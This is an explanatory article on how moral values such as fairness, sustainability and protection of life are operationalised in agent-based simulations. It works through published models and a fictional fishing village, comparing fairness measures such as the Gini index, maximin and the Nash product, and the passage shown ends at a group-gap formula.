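# Encoding fairness, sustainability and the protection of life as variables in agent-based simulations

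## Agent-based simulations and the places a moral value can enter them

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many decision-makers, called agents, act step by step and produce an overall result through their interactions. An agent may represent a person, a household, a firm or a fishing boat. Researchers use these models to study epidemics, energy systems, tax policy and fisheries, mostly where the behaviour of the whole is hard to work out from that of any one member.

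Some of these researchers also want their models to include moral values such as fairness, sustainability or the protection of life. But a program computes only with the variables its author gave it. If no variable records who went hungry, the results can't show hunger and the agents can't act to prevent it. Someone therefore has to define each value as a quantity, and there is usually more than one way to do it.

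### What happens in a run

The state of a simulation is the set of all its variables at one moment, such as where each agent is, what it owns, and how much of a resource remains. In each time step the agents act and the program updates the state. A run is one execution from the starting state to the end. Most models include chance, and a single number, the random seed, determines the sequence of pseudorandom draws, so reusing a seed reproduces the run exactly. Because a new seed gives a different history, modellers normally average over many runs before drawing conclusions.

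Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell presented in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*, is a good small example of an agent-based simulation. In its simplest form, which Kearney, Mattison and Thompson describe in *Case Study*, the world is a grid whose cells hold sugar. Each agent has a reserve of sugar, a metabolism (the rate at which it burns sugar) and a range of sight. At every time step, the agent looks at the cells within range and moves to the one with the most sugar. An agent dies if it burns its whole reserve before finding more.

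Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape* describes a version in which 400 agents start on the grid and the sugar grows back at one unit per step, which is too little to feed them all. The population drops quickly, then slowly, and levels off at around 250. Agents with a high metabolism or short sight are most likely to starve, and the survivors accumulate sugar without limit.

In Modeling Commons' *Sugarscape 3 Wealth Distribution*, agents only look for sugar, yet an unequal distribution of wealth emerges without anyone having programmed it. The modeller tracks this inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0 (all equal) to nearly 1 (one agent holds everything). If the modeller computes the index over living agents, the 150 or so who starved have no effect on it, so accounting for them requires a second variable, a count of deaths.

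The modeller also decides the order of events within a step. In the version that JuliaDynamics documents, the environment's rule, which regrows the sugar, runs first, and then all the agents move in random order. If the agents moved before the sugar grew back, the same rules would produce somewhat different numbers.

### Describing people who hold values, and judging by a value

Modellers put values into simulations for two reasons. One is that real people hold values, so a model of people that omits values may predict badly. The other is to judge whether an outcome is good, or to steer the agents toward a good one. Modellers use the word "fairness" in both kinds of work, so the two are easy to confuse.

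Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, were describing. They simulated the ultimatum game, a standard psychology experiment in which one player demands a share of a sum of money and the other either accepts, or refuses and leaves both with nothing. Their agents weigh wealth against fairness. The satisfaction of wealth rises in proportion to the money *r* that a player receives. For fairness, with *P* as the whole sum, they wrote:

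s(r) = 1 − |0.5P − r| / 0.5P

The result is 1 at an even split and 0 when one player takes everything. A player who receives 560 out of 1,000 scores 0.88.

Mercuur and colleagues then searched for the mix of weights that made simulated play most like data from human players, averaging over 100 runs per setting. With the best-fitting weights, the agents demanded 561 on average and accepted 82% of demands, compared with 562 and 81% for the humans. Agents that valued only money and learned from what they won made similar demands (551) but accepted only 60% of them.

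The match is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the search adjusted two numbers to fit two averages. The agents with values also never change their behaviour between rounds, while human players do, slightly. Still, this is the right kind of test for a descriptive model. If the human players had been greedier, a greedier model would have fit better, and the test is not evidence about whether people *ought* to choose an even split.

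Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, set out to steer. Their designer proceeds in four steps:

1. List the variables that make up the state.
2. Write the rules that govern how one state leads to the next, with adjustable numbers in them.
3. Choose a value and write a function of the state to stand for it.
4. Let an optimisation algorithm search for the rules that score highest on that function.

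Montes and Sierra's running example is a toy society that collects and redistributes taxes, so the adjustable numbers belong to the tax system. They acknowledge that the designer has complete control over what the value means. The algorithm finds the best rules for the function it receives, but it cannot check whether that function really measures equality.

Another problem is deciding whose values to judge a policy by. In *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem*, Perello-Moragues and Noriega (2019) distinguish effective policies, whose outcomes match the declared objectives, from good policies, whose outcomes are good by the values of the people affected. In their example of urban water, a policy-maker who wants a safe supply may measure it by litres used per person per day and nitrates per litre. A steep tariff on heavy users could reduce water use to the target, but a large, poor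 household might still have good reason to call the policy bad.

A descriptive model is wrong when people don't behave as it predicts, so behavioural data can expose its errors. Those data alone cannot show that a judging model has given a high score to something that people, on reflection, would not call fair.

### Four places for a value

A moral value can be encoded in an agent-based simulation as an outcome measure, an agent's motive, a rule or limit on actions, or part of the institution that governs the agents.

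An outcome measure is a formula that the modeller applies after a run, such as the Gini index in Sugarscape. Agents have no access to the measure, which has the advantage that they cannot exploit it, but also means that it has no influence on their behaviour.

Sierra and colleagues (2021) describe two uses for values in decision-making: comparing the worth of two states of the world and deciding which of two actions is better. Comparing states requires only an outcome measure, but an agent can choose its actions by a value only if that value is among its motives.

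In *Simulations with Values*, Heidari, Jensen and Dignum built a simulated fishing village this way, with four time steps per month. Villagers take jobs, organise or attend events, and donate to the council or keep their money. Each villager has a tank for each value, with a threshold that reflects how much the value matters to that person. The tank drains by 5 every step and fills when the villager acts in line with the value. Villagers attend first to the tank with the largest shortfall relative to its threshold. Suppose universalism (roughly, concern for all people and for nature) has a threshold of 70 and stands at 35, while power has a threshold of 20 and stands at 15. The shortfalls are 50% and 25%, so the villager looks for something universalist to do.

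Heidari and colleagues compared a simulated village that ranks power high (power 80, universalism 30) with one that ranks universalism high (universalism 70, power 20). In the power village, people hold the maximum number of commercial events and fewer of them fish. The factory gets less fish and offers fewer jobs, and more people work outside the village. In the universalist village, people donate, and the number of fishers and captains is almost always at its maximum.

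Concern for nature led to so much fishing in that last result because the modellers had listed fishing among the jobs that satisfy universalism, by way of "unity with nature". The link is defensible, since some people do fish to feel close to the sea. The plotted results cover ages, jobs, donations and events but not the fish stock, so the reader cannot tell how the emphasis on universalism affected the fish. If a modeller had tied universalism to leaving fish in the water, the same value would have produced a different village.

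An agent's motives can also come from the numerical rewards it learns from, or from a text prompt that mentions the value, if a large language model generates its decisions.

A rule works on the actions themselves. Montes and Sierra distinguish rules that make a forbidden action unavailable from rules that agents can disobey at the risk of a sanction. The difference matters when the rule protects something important, because a sanction may not protect it. If the fine for sailing in a storm is 5 fish and the chance of detection is even, the expected fine is 2.5 fish. A fisher who weighs only fish and expects to gain 4 by sailing will therefore sail. A strict limit is a condition that no permitted action or outcome may break, whatever the gain, so the expected catch is irrelevant. Simulations can enforce limits perfectly, but real harbours mostly cannot, and modellers who want to advise a real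 harbour should take this into account.

An institution, such as a tax office or a council that sets quotas, can bring a moral value into a simulation without making the agents less selfish, because it changes what their actions lead to. In *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023), for example, a 20% income tax changes the state that follows from receiving a salary, leaving the worker with less money. In *The AI Economist* (2020), a planner sets tax rates for simulated workers, who adjust their behaviour in response, and equality is one of the measures used to compare results. A large language model has a similar role in *TaxAgent* (2025), with a modest gain in equality. Over 120 simulated months, its equality score settled between 0.6 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect equality, which overlaps with the range of 0.6 to 0.65 under fixed US federal rates.

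Montes and Sierra give a practical argument for putting values into the norms rather than the agents: the host of a system often has no access to the inner workings of the agents that other people bring to it. The price is that everything then depends on how the agents respond. (They file rules and institutions together under "norms", and the boundary is indeed blurry. A quota is a rule for the fisher and an instrument for the council.)

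Many models encode moral values in several places at once. *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (Aguilera, Montes and colleagues, 2024) simulates citizens of Barcelona who act on their most urgent needs, such as food, shelter and company. The institution is a set of real or proposed policies written as conditions and effects. One policy adds 735 to the wealth of anyone who has nothing at the end of the month, and another fines people for sleeping on the street. The outcome measure is inequality of wealth.

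Aguilera and colleagues report that policies which discriminate against the poor are associated with higher inequality. Part of that result is nearly automatic, since a rule that takes money from people who sleep rough will tend to widen the wealth gap however people respond. How the citizens' behaviour adds to or offsets this direct effect is more interesting, but a wealth index alone does not separate the two. An irrigation model by Perello-Moragues and Noriega is built similarly, with two policies that rest on different values and farmers who follow values of their own.

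### How common this is, and whose theories modellers borrow

Despite these examples, Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues write that explicitly embedding values in agent-based models is "not yet common practice" in *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems*, a January 2024 editorial for the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. This is the judgement of four specialists, who give no count of models to support it. They were introducing eight papers that the journal had collected because they dealt with values. Those papers cannot show how rare such work is elsewhere, but they do give an idea of what modellers use.

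The theories of values in these simulations come mostly from psychology, which Melnyk and colleagues attribute to the large body of survey evidence behind psychological theories. Four of the eight papers draw on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of basic values also underlies the tanks in the fishing simulation above. One uses the philosopher John Dewey's account of how values change, one uses a theory of how people form opinions, and two name no theory of values. Despite the popularity of survey-based theories, half of the papers have no empirical data for the values in their models.

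This matters more for judging outcomes than for describing behaviour. A modeller can use a theory of what people rank highly to predict how a fisher will probably choose between power and universalism, but not to decide what a fair division of the catch would be. Philosophers address that question, but Melnyk and colleagues warn that philosophical accounts can be too abstract to connect with observations or formal theories. A modeller therefore cannot take a formula for judging outcomes directly from either surveys or philosophy.

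### A village with four fishers

A fictional village with invented figures illustrates the difficulty. The village must choose among three fishing policies. Villagers X1 and X2 belong to one family, and Y1 and Y2 to another. X1 and Y1 are young, and X2 and Y2 are old. Each cell in the table below gives a villager's catch over ten seasons, then their risk of drowning in that time.

| Villager | Seasons of life left | Open access | Family quotas | Low equal quota |
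|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (young) | 40 | 40; no risk | 24; 0.05 | 12; no risk |
| X2 (old) | 12 | 10; 0.20 | 24; 0.05 | 12; no risk |
| Y1 (young) | 40 | 40; no risk | 16; 0.05 | 12; 0.15 |
| Y2 (old) | 12 | 10; 0.20 | 16; 0.05 | 12; no risk |
| Total catch per season | | 10 | 8 | 4.8 |

Under the low equal quota Y1 guards the stock at sea, which is why that one villager carries all the danger.

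The fish stock starts at its maximum of 100. Each time step is one season, in which the villagers take their catch and then 5 units regrow, up to the maximum. The total catch is the same every season. In the first season of open access, the stock falls from 100 to 90 and recovers to 95. If regrowth came before the catch, the full stock could not grow and the season would end at 90. If the villagers fish the stock down to zero, it never recovers.

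Drowning is the only random event in the model. A risk of 0.20 means that, over many runs with different seeds, the villager drowns within the ten seasons in about one run out of five. When someone drowns, another member of the household takes over and the catches do not change. This keeps the sums simple, but it also means that a modeller cannot tell from the catches, however they are added up, whether anyone drowned.

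The three policies are institutions. The villagers have no motives yet and land the amounts listed in the table. There are no limits either, but the village could adopt one, such as ruling out any policy that exposes any one person to more than a certain risk.

The best policy depends on which fisher is considered and whether the measure is catch or safety. X1 and Y1 do best under open access, where they catch 40 each and face no danger. X2 and Y2 both catch the most under family quotas but are safest under the low equal quota, though the choice affects Y2's catch less. These comparisons leave out the fish stock and whoever will fish there after the ten seasons.

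## From a moral word to a number

To judge which of the village's three policies is the most sustainable, someone first has to decide what "sustainable" requires and which variables measure it. Designers of physical products face the same problem, and one of their methods also works well in simulations.

### From value to requirement

In *Design for values*, the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel (2024) splits the work into two stages. The designer first chooses a conception, which is one of several rival, specific accounts of what a moral word requires, and then translates it into norms and requirements for a particular setting.

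Van de Poel's example is a health app, which can respect privacy in three different ways depending on what privacy means. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after some time. If it means control, the app can hold far more data, as long as users decide who sees it and can change their minds. If it means that information should flow only where people find it appropriate, for example to a doctor but not to an employer, the designer has to build those norms into the app.

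In 2013 van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy, a diagram for this work. The value is at the top, the norms that define what respecting it means in context are in the middle, and requirements that a designer can check are at the bottom. A modeller can also read the diagram upward by asking what each requirement is for, which is a good way to find the values in someone else's model.

IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* points out that the steps down the hierarchy are translations, not deductions. In its example, respect for users' autonomy leads to a norm against manipulating their decisions, and the norm leads to a requirement that the system show the pros and cons of each option. Someone could accept the norm and still think the requirement is a poor way to meet it. Van de Poel's lecture slides, also titled *Design for values*, suggest checking whether meeting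 the requirements would count as an instance of respecting the value. This check is a matter of judgement, and it comes before any statistical test of whether the finished measure is valid.

Delft Design for Values (2018), reporting on one of his lectures, criticises the 2013 paper for undervaluing the choice of a conception. This matters for modellers because a diagram that goes directly from "sustainability" to a list of norms does not show that choice, which is the most contestable step.

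A simulation also needs more detail than most designs do. "Leave enough fish" might do as an instruction to a harbour council, but a program cannot compute it. The full procedure is therefore:

1. Choose a conception of the value.
2. Derive norms from the conception.
3. Derive requirements from the norms.
4. Fix what the program counts, for whom, over what period, in what unit, and what counts as better.

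The outcome is an operationalisation, a measurable quantity that stands for the value. Step 4 looks technical, but it can reverse a moral verdict.

### Two routes from "sustainability"

The slides include a hierarchy for biofuel that divides sustainability into several strands. One strand, justice between generations, leads to a requirement that the fuel be renewable. Another, justice within the present generation, leads to a norm against raising food prices, and so to a requirement that the crop be inedible. Fuel made from maize would be renewable but would fail the second requirement because maize is edible.

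In the fishing village, sustainability can similarly concern either the people who will fish there later or the present villagers' ability to keep living from the sea. The table expresses each conception as a number, assuming that each villager needs 1.5 fish per season.

| | Fish for later fishers | A living for present villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Do not run down the stock | Leave nobody with less than they need |
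| Requirement | A full stock of 100 | An average catch of at least 1.5 per season |
| What the program counts | Fish in the water | Villagers who meet the requirement |
| For whom | Whoever fishes after season ten | The four villagers |
| Period | The end of season ten | All ten seasons |
| Unit | Fish | People |
| Better | More | More |
| **Open access** | 50 | 2 |
| **Family quotas** | 70 | 4 |
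| **Low equal quota** | 100 | 0 |

The stock figures follow from the catch and the regrowth. Under open access, the villagers catch 10 fish per season and 5 grow back, so the stock falls by 5. It falls by 3 per season under family quotas. Under the low equal quota, the villagers catch 4.8, which regrowth fully replaces. For the other column, the old villagers catch 1 fish each season under open access, and everyone catches 1.2 under the low equal quota. Both amounts are too little to live on.

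The low equal quota is therefore the most sustainable policy by one measure and the least sustainable by the other, because the two measures protect different people.

Smaller choices also affect the results. If a villager needs only 1.2 fish, the low equal quota supports all four people and ties with family quotas. If the program instead counts households, each needing 3 fish, open access supports both families, since each lands 5 per season. Unlike counting by person, counting by household assumes that the young share with the old. The period measured also affects how bad open access looks. After one season, the stocks under the three policies are 95, 97 and 100, so a modeller who stopped there might see little reason to choose between them.

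Units can also mislead in real policy work. Noriega and Plaza (2022), in *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design*, describe a similar procedure for a city's water supply. They use a certain yearly volume of water per person to represent sustainability, and give a 15% cut in domestic use over five years as an example of a target. Total domestic use can rise even when use per person falls. If each resident used 15% less while the population grew by 20%, the city would use 2% more water than before (0.85 × 1.20 = 1.02).

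### The rules of a simulated smart grid

Rémy Chaput's smart-grid simulation is a useful case because he published the exact conditions under which an action supports or defeats a value. His agents share an electricity network, where they can buy, sell, give away and consume energy. The rules cover affordability, environmental sustainability, inclusiveness and security of supply. One of the rules for environmental sustainability reads:

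`valueDefeat(buy_energy(X), "promote_grid_autonomy") :- X > 100.`

In words, buying an amount X defeats the aim of grid autonomy if X is greater than 100. The other conditions for environmental sustainability concern either the same aim or a balance of supply and demand:

| Action, with amount X | Supports | Defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Buy energy | Autonomy, if X ≤ 100 | Autonomy, if X > 100 |
| Sell energy | Autonomy, if X ≤ 100 | Autonomy, if X > 100 |
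| Give energy | Autonomy, if X > 0 | |
| Consume from the grid | Autonomy, if X > 0 | Balance, if X > 100 and over-consumption > 0.3 |
| Consume from storage | | Balance, if X > 100 and energy waste > 0.3 |

These rules favour an agent that trades in small amounts, gives energy away and avoids heavy use at times of over-consumption or waste. No action supports balance, so an agent can do badly on that aim but can't do well. An agent that draws 150 from the grid when over-consumption is 0.4 both supports autonomy and defeats balance, so judging its overall sustainability requires another rule.

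The conditions have no variable for the source of the energy, so buying 100 units of coal power supports sustainability as much as buying 100 units of wind power. They also have no variable for total consumption. An agent can draw any amount from the grid and still support autonomy, as long as over-consumption stays at or below 0.3. Because the threshold of 100 applies to each action separately, an agent that buys 200 units at once defeats sustainability, but one that buys 100 in each of two steps supports it twice.

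Leaving out the energy's source might not matter in a grid where all the energy comes from the same place. Autonomy is a reasonable aim, and perhaps a good proxy for sustainability if the local supply is solar and the outside supply is not. But the proxy would fail in a town with its own coal plant, and the failure would not be detectable under these rules.

Chaput's conditions for inclusiveness depend more on circumstances. When equity is below 0.9, buying energy supports justice if the buyer's well-being is under 90% of the figure for the whole grid, and defeats it if the buyer's well-being is above 120% of that figure. He could likewise have made the sustainability rules depend on the energy's source by adding one more variable.

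Thresholds can also create conflicts between values. Selling more than 100 supports the aim of a better payoff under affordability but defeats autonomy under sustainability, so no sale can support both values. Money and the environment often conflict, but here the conflict is due as much to where the two thresholds are set as to that underlying tension.

### Taxonomies that end in something checkable

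Rules like these record the conception that won. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, propose a structure that keeps the rival conceptions on display. They define a value taxonomy as V = (N, E, I):

- N is a set of nodes. A label node holds a word, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". A property node holds a condition that a program can verify in a given state of the world.
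- E is a set of arrows, each from a more general node to a more specific one, with no loops. A node may have several parents, as "equal treatment" falls under both "equality" and "social justice".
- I gives nodes an importance, which may be undefined.

Property nodes can have no children, so a path that reaches one ends there, in something the program can check.

The running example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to keep out members who ask for help but never offer it. A community that supports older people rejected this, since its older members mostly ask and seldom volunteer. It took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the helpers. Both readings appear under "fairness" in the taxonomy, each with its own properties.

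Even balanced give and take can be measured in two ways. One compares how often a member asked for help with how often that member offered it, and the other compares requests with how often others chose the member to help. Someone who asked four times, offered five times and was chosen once has a fair record by the first measure and a poor one by the second.

Osman and d'Inverno concede that a machine might need only the property nodes. They keep the labels so that people can see what a property stands for and argue about it.

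Their treatment of importance is less convincing. They require a parent's importance to be an average of its children's, and in their example they use the simple average. Suppose a community rates give and take at 0.8 and has no other reading of fairness, so fairness also scores 0.8. If someone adds the even division of work as a second reading, and the community rates it at 0.2, the importance of fairness drops to 0.5 even though nobody cares less about fairness.

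### Whether to ask people or philosophers

A modeller can derive a conception of a value from people by asking what they prefer or watching what they do. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Osman and d'Inverno also prefer to draw values from the people concerned through discussion.

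*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) objects that this derives an "ought" from an "is". People may prefer or practise something unjust, and agents that learn from them will pass the injustice on. Suppose that in the fishing village Y1 has always guarded the stock and nobody complains. A measure of fairness learned from village custom would rate this arrangement as fair, although Y1 alone risks drowning. Woodgate and colleagues instead start from maximin, a principle that philosophers defend with reasons and that aims to make the worst-off individual as well off as possible.

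The argument does not apply to models that only describe behaviour. For models used to judge or steer it, the logic is sound, but the accompanying experiment does not show that taking values from theory works better than learning them from preferences. Woodgate and colleagues compared maximin agents with ordinary learning agents that received rewards for cooperation, in a simulated world of berry-gatherers. The maximin society did better on fairness and on the experience of its worst-off member. But neither society had learned its values from anyone's preferences, so the experiment did not compare the two approaches.

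Defenders of participation can reply that a modeller who turns to moral theory must still choose between theories. As van de Poel's slides note, moral theories conflict and philosophers disagree about which is right. *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an overview of research that includes the maximin agents, accepts that principles can give conflicting advice, that people reasonably disagree about morality, and that a system built on one doctrine may impose it on people who reject it. Theory would also have helped uHelp's designers only a little. Both communities held a respectable view of fairness, and only a conversation revealed that older members rarely volunteer.

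Van de Poel takes a position between the two. He observes that some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, and that this does not make discrimination valuable. He therefore does not accept stakeholders' values without question, but he does not leave the decision to designers either. He suggests that the people involved examine together whether there are good reasons for the values they named. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) supports a version of this with an empirical study, which concludes that different ethical theories bring out different perspectives on a technology and recommends using several.

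This seems the best way to use both. A theory such as maximin can supply a question for the villagers, such as who is worst off under a quota and whether that person could reasonably object. Their answers may reveal a harm that no theory covers, or why the apparent victim is content. The modeller should avoid treating a majority's preference as conclusive.

### Values that resist a number

Two values are incommensurable if no common scale exists on which to compare them. Some people take this as an objection to measuring values at all, and the mathematics gives them a point. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents* represents a value *v* by an alignment function:

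A<sub>v</sub>: E → ℝ

The function assigns a real number to every entity in the set E, which might contain outcomes or actions. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the function ranks every pair of entities. It cannot represent the view that two entities are unequal but neither is better.

Family quotas leave 70 fish and support four villagers, while the low equal quota leaves 100 fish and supports none. A single sustainability score requires an exchange rate between fish and livelihoods, but someone might reasonably hold that each policy is more sustainable in a different respect and that no such rate exists.

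Scores can also depend on arbitrary features of the scale. In an example from van de Poel's slides, three designs receive scores for privacy, with weight 3, and explainability, with weight 2. Design A scores 5 for privacy and 1 for explainability, for a total of 17, which beats design C, with 2 and 5 for a total of 16. If every explainability score doubles, as it would in a move from a five-point to a ten-point scale, and the weights stay the same, C beats A by 26 to 19.

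A modeller can measure the fish and the livelihoods separately and report them side by side, without setting a rate of exchange between them. Osman and d'Inverno allow importance to be a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking, and their properties can be conditions that an action either meets or breaks. This answers the objection for anyone who only reports results, but a program that has to choose a policy by itself still needs some rule for trade-offs.

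Context is a separate difficulty. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes alignment as very unstable, because values are abstract, change over time and depend heavily on the setting. Modellers are better placed than most designers because they write the setting themselves. In the village, a measure only has to suit one sea with a fixed rate of regrowth, but the problem returns when someone applies the measure to a real harbour.

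Some parts of a value are harder to encode because the model's state does not contain them. Van de Poel's slides criticise common fairness metrics for ignoring procedural justice, which concerns how a decision came about, and recognition justice, which concerns whether people receive due respect. A modeller could use one yes-or-no variable to record whether the villagers voted on their quotas. But in a model where the villagers never talk, no variable can show whether the council took the old fishers seriously. It is more sensible to report that gap than to use the nearest available number as a substitute.

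### When values change

A definition that suits everyone today may not suit them later. Van de Poel lists five kinds of value change: a new value appears, an existing value becomes relevant to a technology, values shift in relative importance, people revise their conception of a value, or the same conception starts to require something different in practice. Google Glass prompted a new conception of privacy. People felt that the camera-equipped glasses invaded their privacy even when the wearer was not recording, so a conception that covered only information about people was too narrow.

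De Wildt and van de Poel's *Modelling Value Change* (2024) uses an agent-based simulation to explore how a society's values might change. It follows a pragmatist theory in which values are tools for noticing and solving moral problems. Agents use technologies to meet their needs, and each use can make a moral problem worse. A society that lacks the relevant value doesn't recognise the problem until it becomes too severe to ignore. Agents can then make a value more important, either temporarily or permanently, or try to invent a better technology. Values that nobody needs for a while fade away.

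In their illustration, a society that cares about safety and reliability chooses coal over nuclear power. Pollution builds up unnoticed until sustainability emerges as a value. This new value makes coal less acceptable and may lead the society to invent wind power.

De Wildt and van de Poel ran the model 7,168 times with different settings and looked for four phenomena:

- **Stable values.** Societies that forgot their values quickly noticed most problems only once they were severe, and suffered more severe problems overall.
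- **Openness to change.** Closed societies coped worse with sudden large changes in needs. Open ones had fewer recognised problems but created more new ones.
- **Moral revolutions.** Sudden, large shifts in the importance of values followed periods with about 30% more moral problems than average.
- **Lock-in.** Some societies went on using a technology that they considered unacceptable. The modellers had expected this where values changed and innovation was low, but the results did not confirm it, and several of the larger lock-ins occurred where innovation was high.

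These results show that the theory can produce such patterns, not that real societies work this way. De Wildt and van de Poel did not compare the model with real data, and they admit that they often cannot tell whether a result comes from the theory or from their other modelling choices. The finding on stable values follows almost directly from the model's assumption that a society needs a value to notice a problem early. They also added that phenomenon to their list only after finding that values could vanish from the model, which they thought undesirable. The code is public on CoMSES as *Modelling value change*, so anyone who doubts an assumption can change it.

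The simulation gives only partial support to the case against fixed definitions. Its values appear, disappear and change in importance, but they have no detailed content that a society could reinterpret, so it does not cover the kind of change that Google Glass brought about. De Wildt and van de Poel also compared societies on a fixed scale, by the total severity of their moral problems. They needed a fixed scale because, if it had moved with each society's values, a falling score could have meant either fewer problems or lower standards.

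A modeller therefore has good reason to keep a definition fixed while comparing policies and to revise it between studies. There is also reason to revise it between places. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) found that firefighters in Costa Rica held categorically different values from firefighters in Catalonia.

An outcome measure is easy to revise if the modeller has saved the full history of each run, including every catch, stock level and drowning. The modeller can then apply a new conception of sustainability by changing the formula, without rerunning the simulation. Agents that learned their behaviour from the old definition are harder to update, because they have to learn again.

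## Measuring fairness between individuals and between groups

Modellers seldom have to invent a formula for measuring fairness, because economists and philosophers have already proposed many. These formulas, however, rank outcomes differently. In the fishing village, for example, each of the three policies comes first on at least one well-known measure.

### Four ways to score a division

Suppose that n people receive the amounts x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, with a mean of m. In the village, n is 4 and the amounts are the catches over ten seasons. Four common measures are:

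- Total = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>n</sub>
- Minimum = the smallest of x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>
- Gini index = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> |x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>| / (2n²m)
- Nash product = x<sub>1</sub> × x<sub>2</sub> × … × x<sub>n</sub>

| Measure | Better | Open access | Family quotas | Low equal quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Higher | **100** | 80 | 48 |
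| Minimum | Higher | 10 | **16** | 12 |
| Gini index | Lower | 0.30 | 0.10 | **0** |
| Nash product | Higher | **160,000** | 147,456 | 20,736 |

The Gini index takes the most calculation. Under open access, each young villager catches 30 more fish than each old one, which makes four unequal pairs. The formula counts every pair twice, so the differences add up to 240. Dividing by 2 × 4² × 25, or 800, gives 0.30.

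Ranking policies by total catch follows the utilitarian view that the best outcome is the one with the most good in it, whoever receives it. Everyone's fish count the same, which is fair in one sense, but catches of 97, 1, 1 and 1 would score as well as open access. Most utilitarians would object to adding up fish rather than welfare. A tenth fish usually does more for a hungry villager than a fortieth does for a well-fed one, so ranking by total welfare would favour more even divisions.

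The minimum represents maximin, the principle Woodgate and colleagues used to train their berry-gatherers. Modellers usually credit it to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people choosing their society's rules without knowing their own place in it would accept inequalities only where these work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Family quotas do best on this measure because every villager lands at least 16 fish. They also change who is worst off. Y1, who lands 40 fish under open access, becomes one of the two worst-off villagers under family quotas.

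A minimum over ten seasons of fishing is very different from what Rawls proposed, and modellers who describe a simulation as Rawlsian often mean only that it calculates a minimum. Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and he judged people's prospects over a whole life. He measured those prospects in "primary goods" such as income, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect, and he ranked equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity above the principle. He preferred to call it the difference principle and to reserve "maximin" for a rule about choosing under uncertainty.

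When a simulation maximises the minimum across a society, the choice of quantity can matter a great deal. *In (Stochastic) Search of a Fairer Alife* (Volinskiy, Cuthbertson and Ardakanian, 2018) describes simulations of small economies in which agents with randomly drawn tastes get utility from leisure and consumption. Long working hours over a lifetime raise an agent's chance of dying, a risk the agents ignore when they choose their hours. In the baseline, each agent maximised its own utility. When the program instead maximised the lowest utility in the society, mortality rose to about five times the baseline, and to nearly seven times if a central planner also set everyone's hours. Some agents got little utility from anything, so the whole society worked longer hours, and more agents died, to raise those agents' utility slightly.

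Volinskiy and colleagues accept that their set-up may have been biased against the supposedly fairer societies. Rawls avoids this particular problem by measuring primary goods, so someone who has plenty but enjoys none of it does not count as badly off. The village's minimum avoids it too, because it is measured in fish.

Even when the unit is sensible, maximin can give awkward results. It ranks catches of 17, 17, 17 and 17 above catches of 16, 60, 60 and 60, because only the minimum counts. If the lowest catch is 16 either way, it also rates giving the next villager 16 or 20 equally. Volinskiy and colleagues mention a stricter standard from computer networking, max-min fairness, under which an allocation qualifies only if nobody can get more without taking from someone who has the same or less. Under that standard, the next villager would get 20, as long as nobody else loses by it.

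The Nash product comes from John Nash's work on bargaining and is a compromise between the total and the minimum. It compares changes by proportion, so doubling one person's catch exactly makes up for halving another's. Maximising the product gives the same choice as maximising the sum of the logarithms, which network engineers call proportional fairness. Moving from open access to family quotas multiplies X2's catch by 2.4, Y2's by 1.6, X1's by 0.6 and Y1's by 0.4. The product of these four factors is 0.92, so by this measure the old villagers' gains do not quite make up for the young villagers' losses.

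That narrow result depends on the baseline used for each villager's catch. Nash multiplied people's gains over what they would have without an agreement. If each villager could land 2 fish in ten seasons without one, the modeller should subtract 2 from every catch before multiplying. The products become 92,416 for open access and 94,864 for family quotas, so family quotas score higher.

### The objection from levelling down

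The low equal quota gets a perfect score on the Gini index, although every villager catches fewer fish under it than under family quotas. X1 and X2 each catch 12 fewer, and Y1 and Y2 each catch 4 fewer.

The philosopher Derek Parfit called the problem raised by this kind of case the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then making the better-off worse off improves the world in at least one way, even when nobody benefits, and many people find that absurd. A common reply, which Larry Temkin has defended at length, accepts the conclusion but denies that it is absurd. Equality is only one of the things that matter, so the equal quota can be better with respect to equality and still much worse overall. Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On that view, losing the fish is not good in any way. The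 Nash product behaves in this way, since an extra fish increases it more when it goes to someone with a small catch.

Both replies are reasons not to rank policies by the Gini index alone. The economist Amartya Sen suggested multiplying the mean by one minus the Gini index, which penalises both inequality and waste. This gives 17.5 for open access, 18 for family quotas and 12 for the low equal quota. The low equal quota may still be justified on grounds of sustainability rather than fairness, because it keeps the stock full.

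The low equal quota also puts the whole risk of drowning on Y1, even though every villager catches the same amount. If a modeller computes the Gini index over the villagers' risks of drowning instead of their catches, it is 0.50 under open access, 0 under family quotas and 0.75 under the low equal quota. With four people, 0.75 is the highest value the index can take.

### Choosing the groups

All four measures ignore who receives what. If the X family had both of the 40-fish catches under open access and the Y family had both of the 10s, the total, the minimum, the Gini index and the Nash product would stay exactly as they are. A modeller who worries about discrimination needs a measure that includes group membership, and the simplest is the group gap:

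Group gap = | mean outcome of group A − mean outcome of group B |

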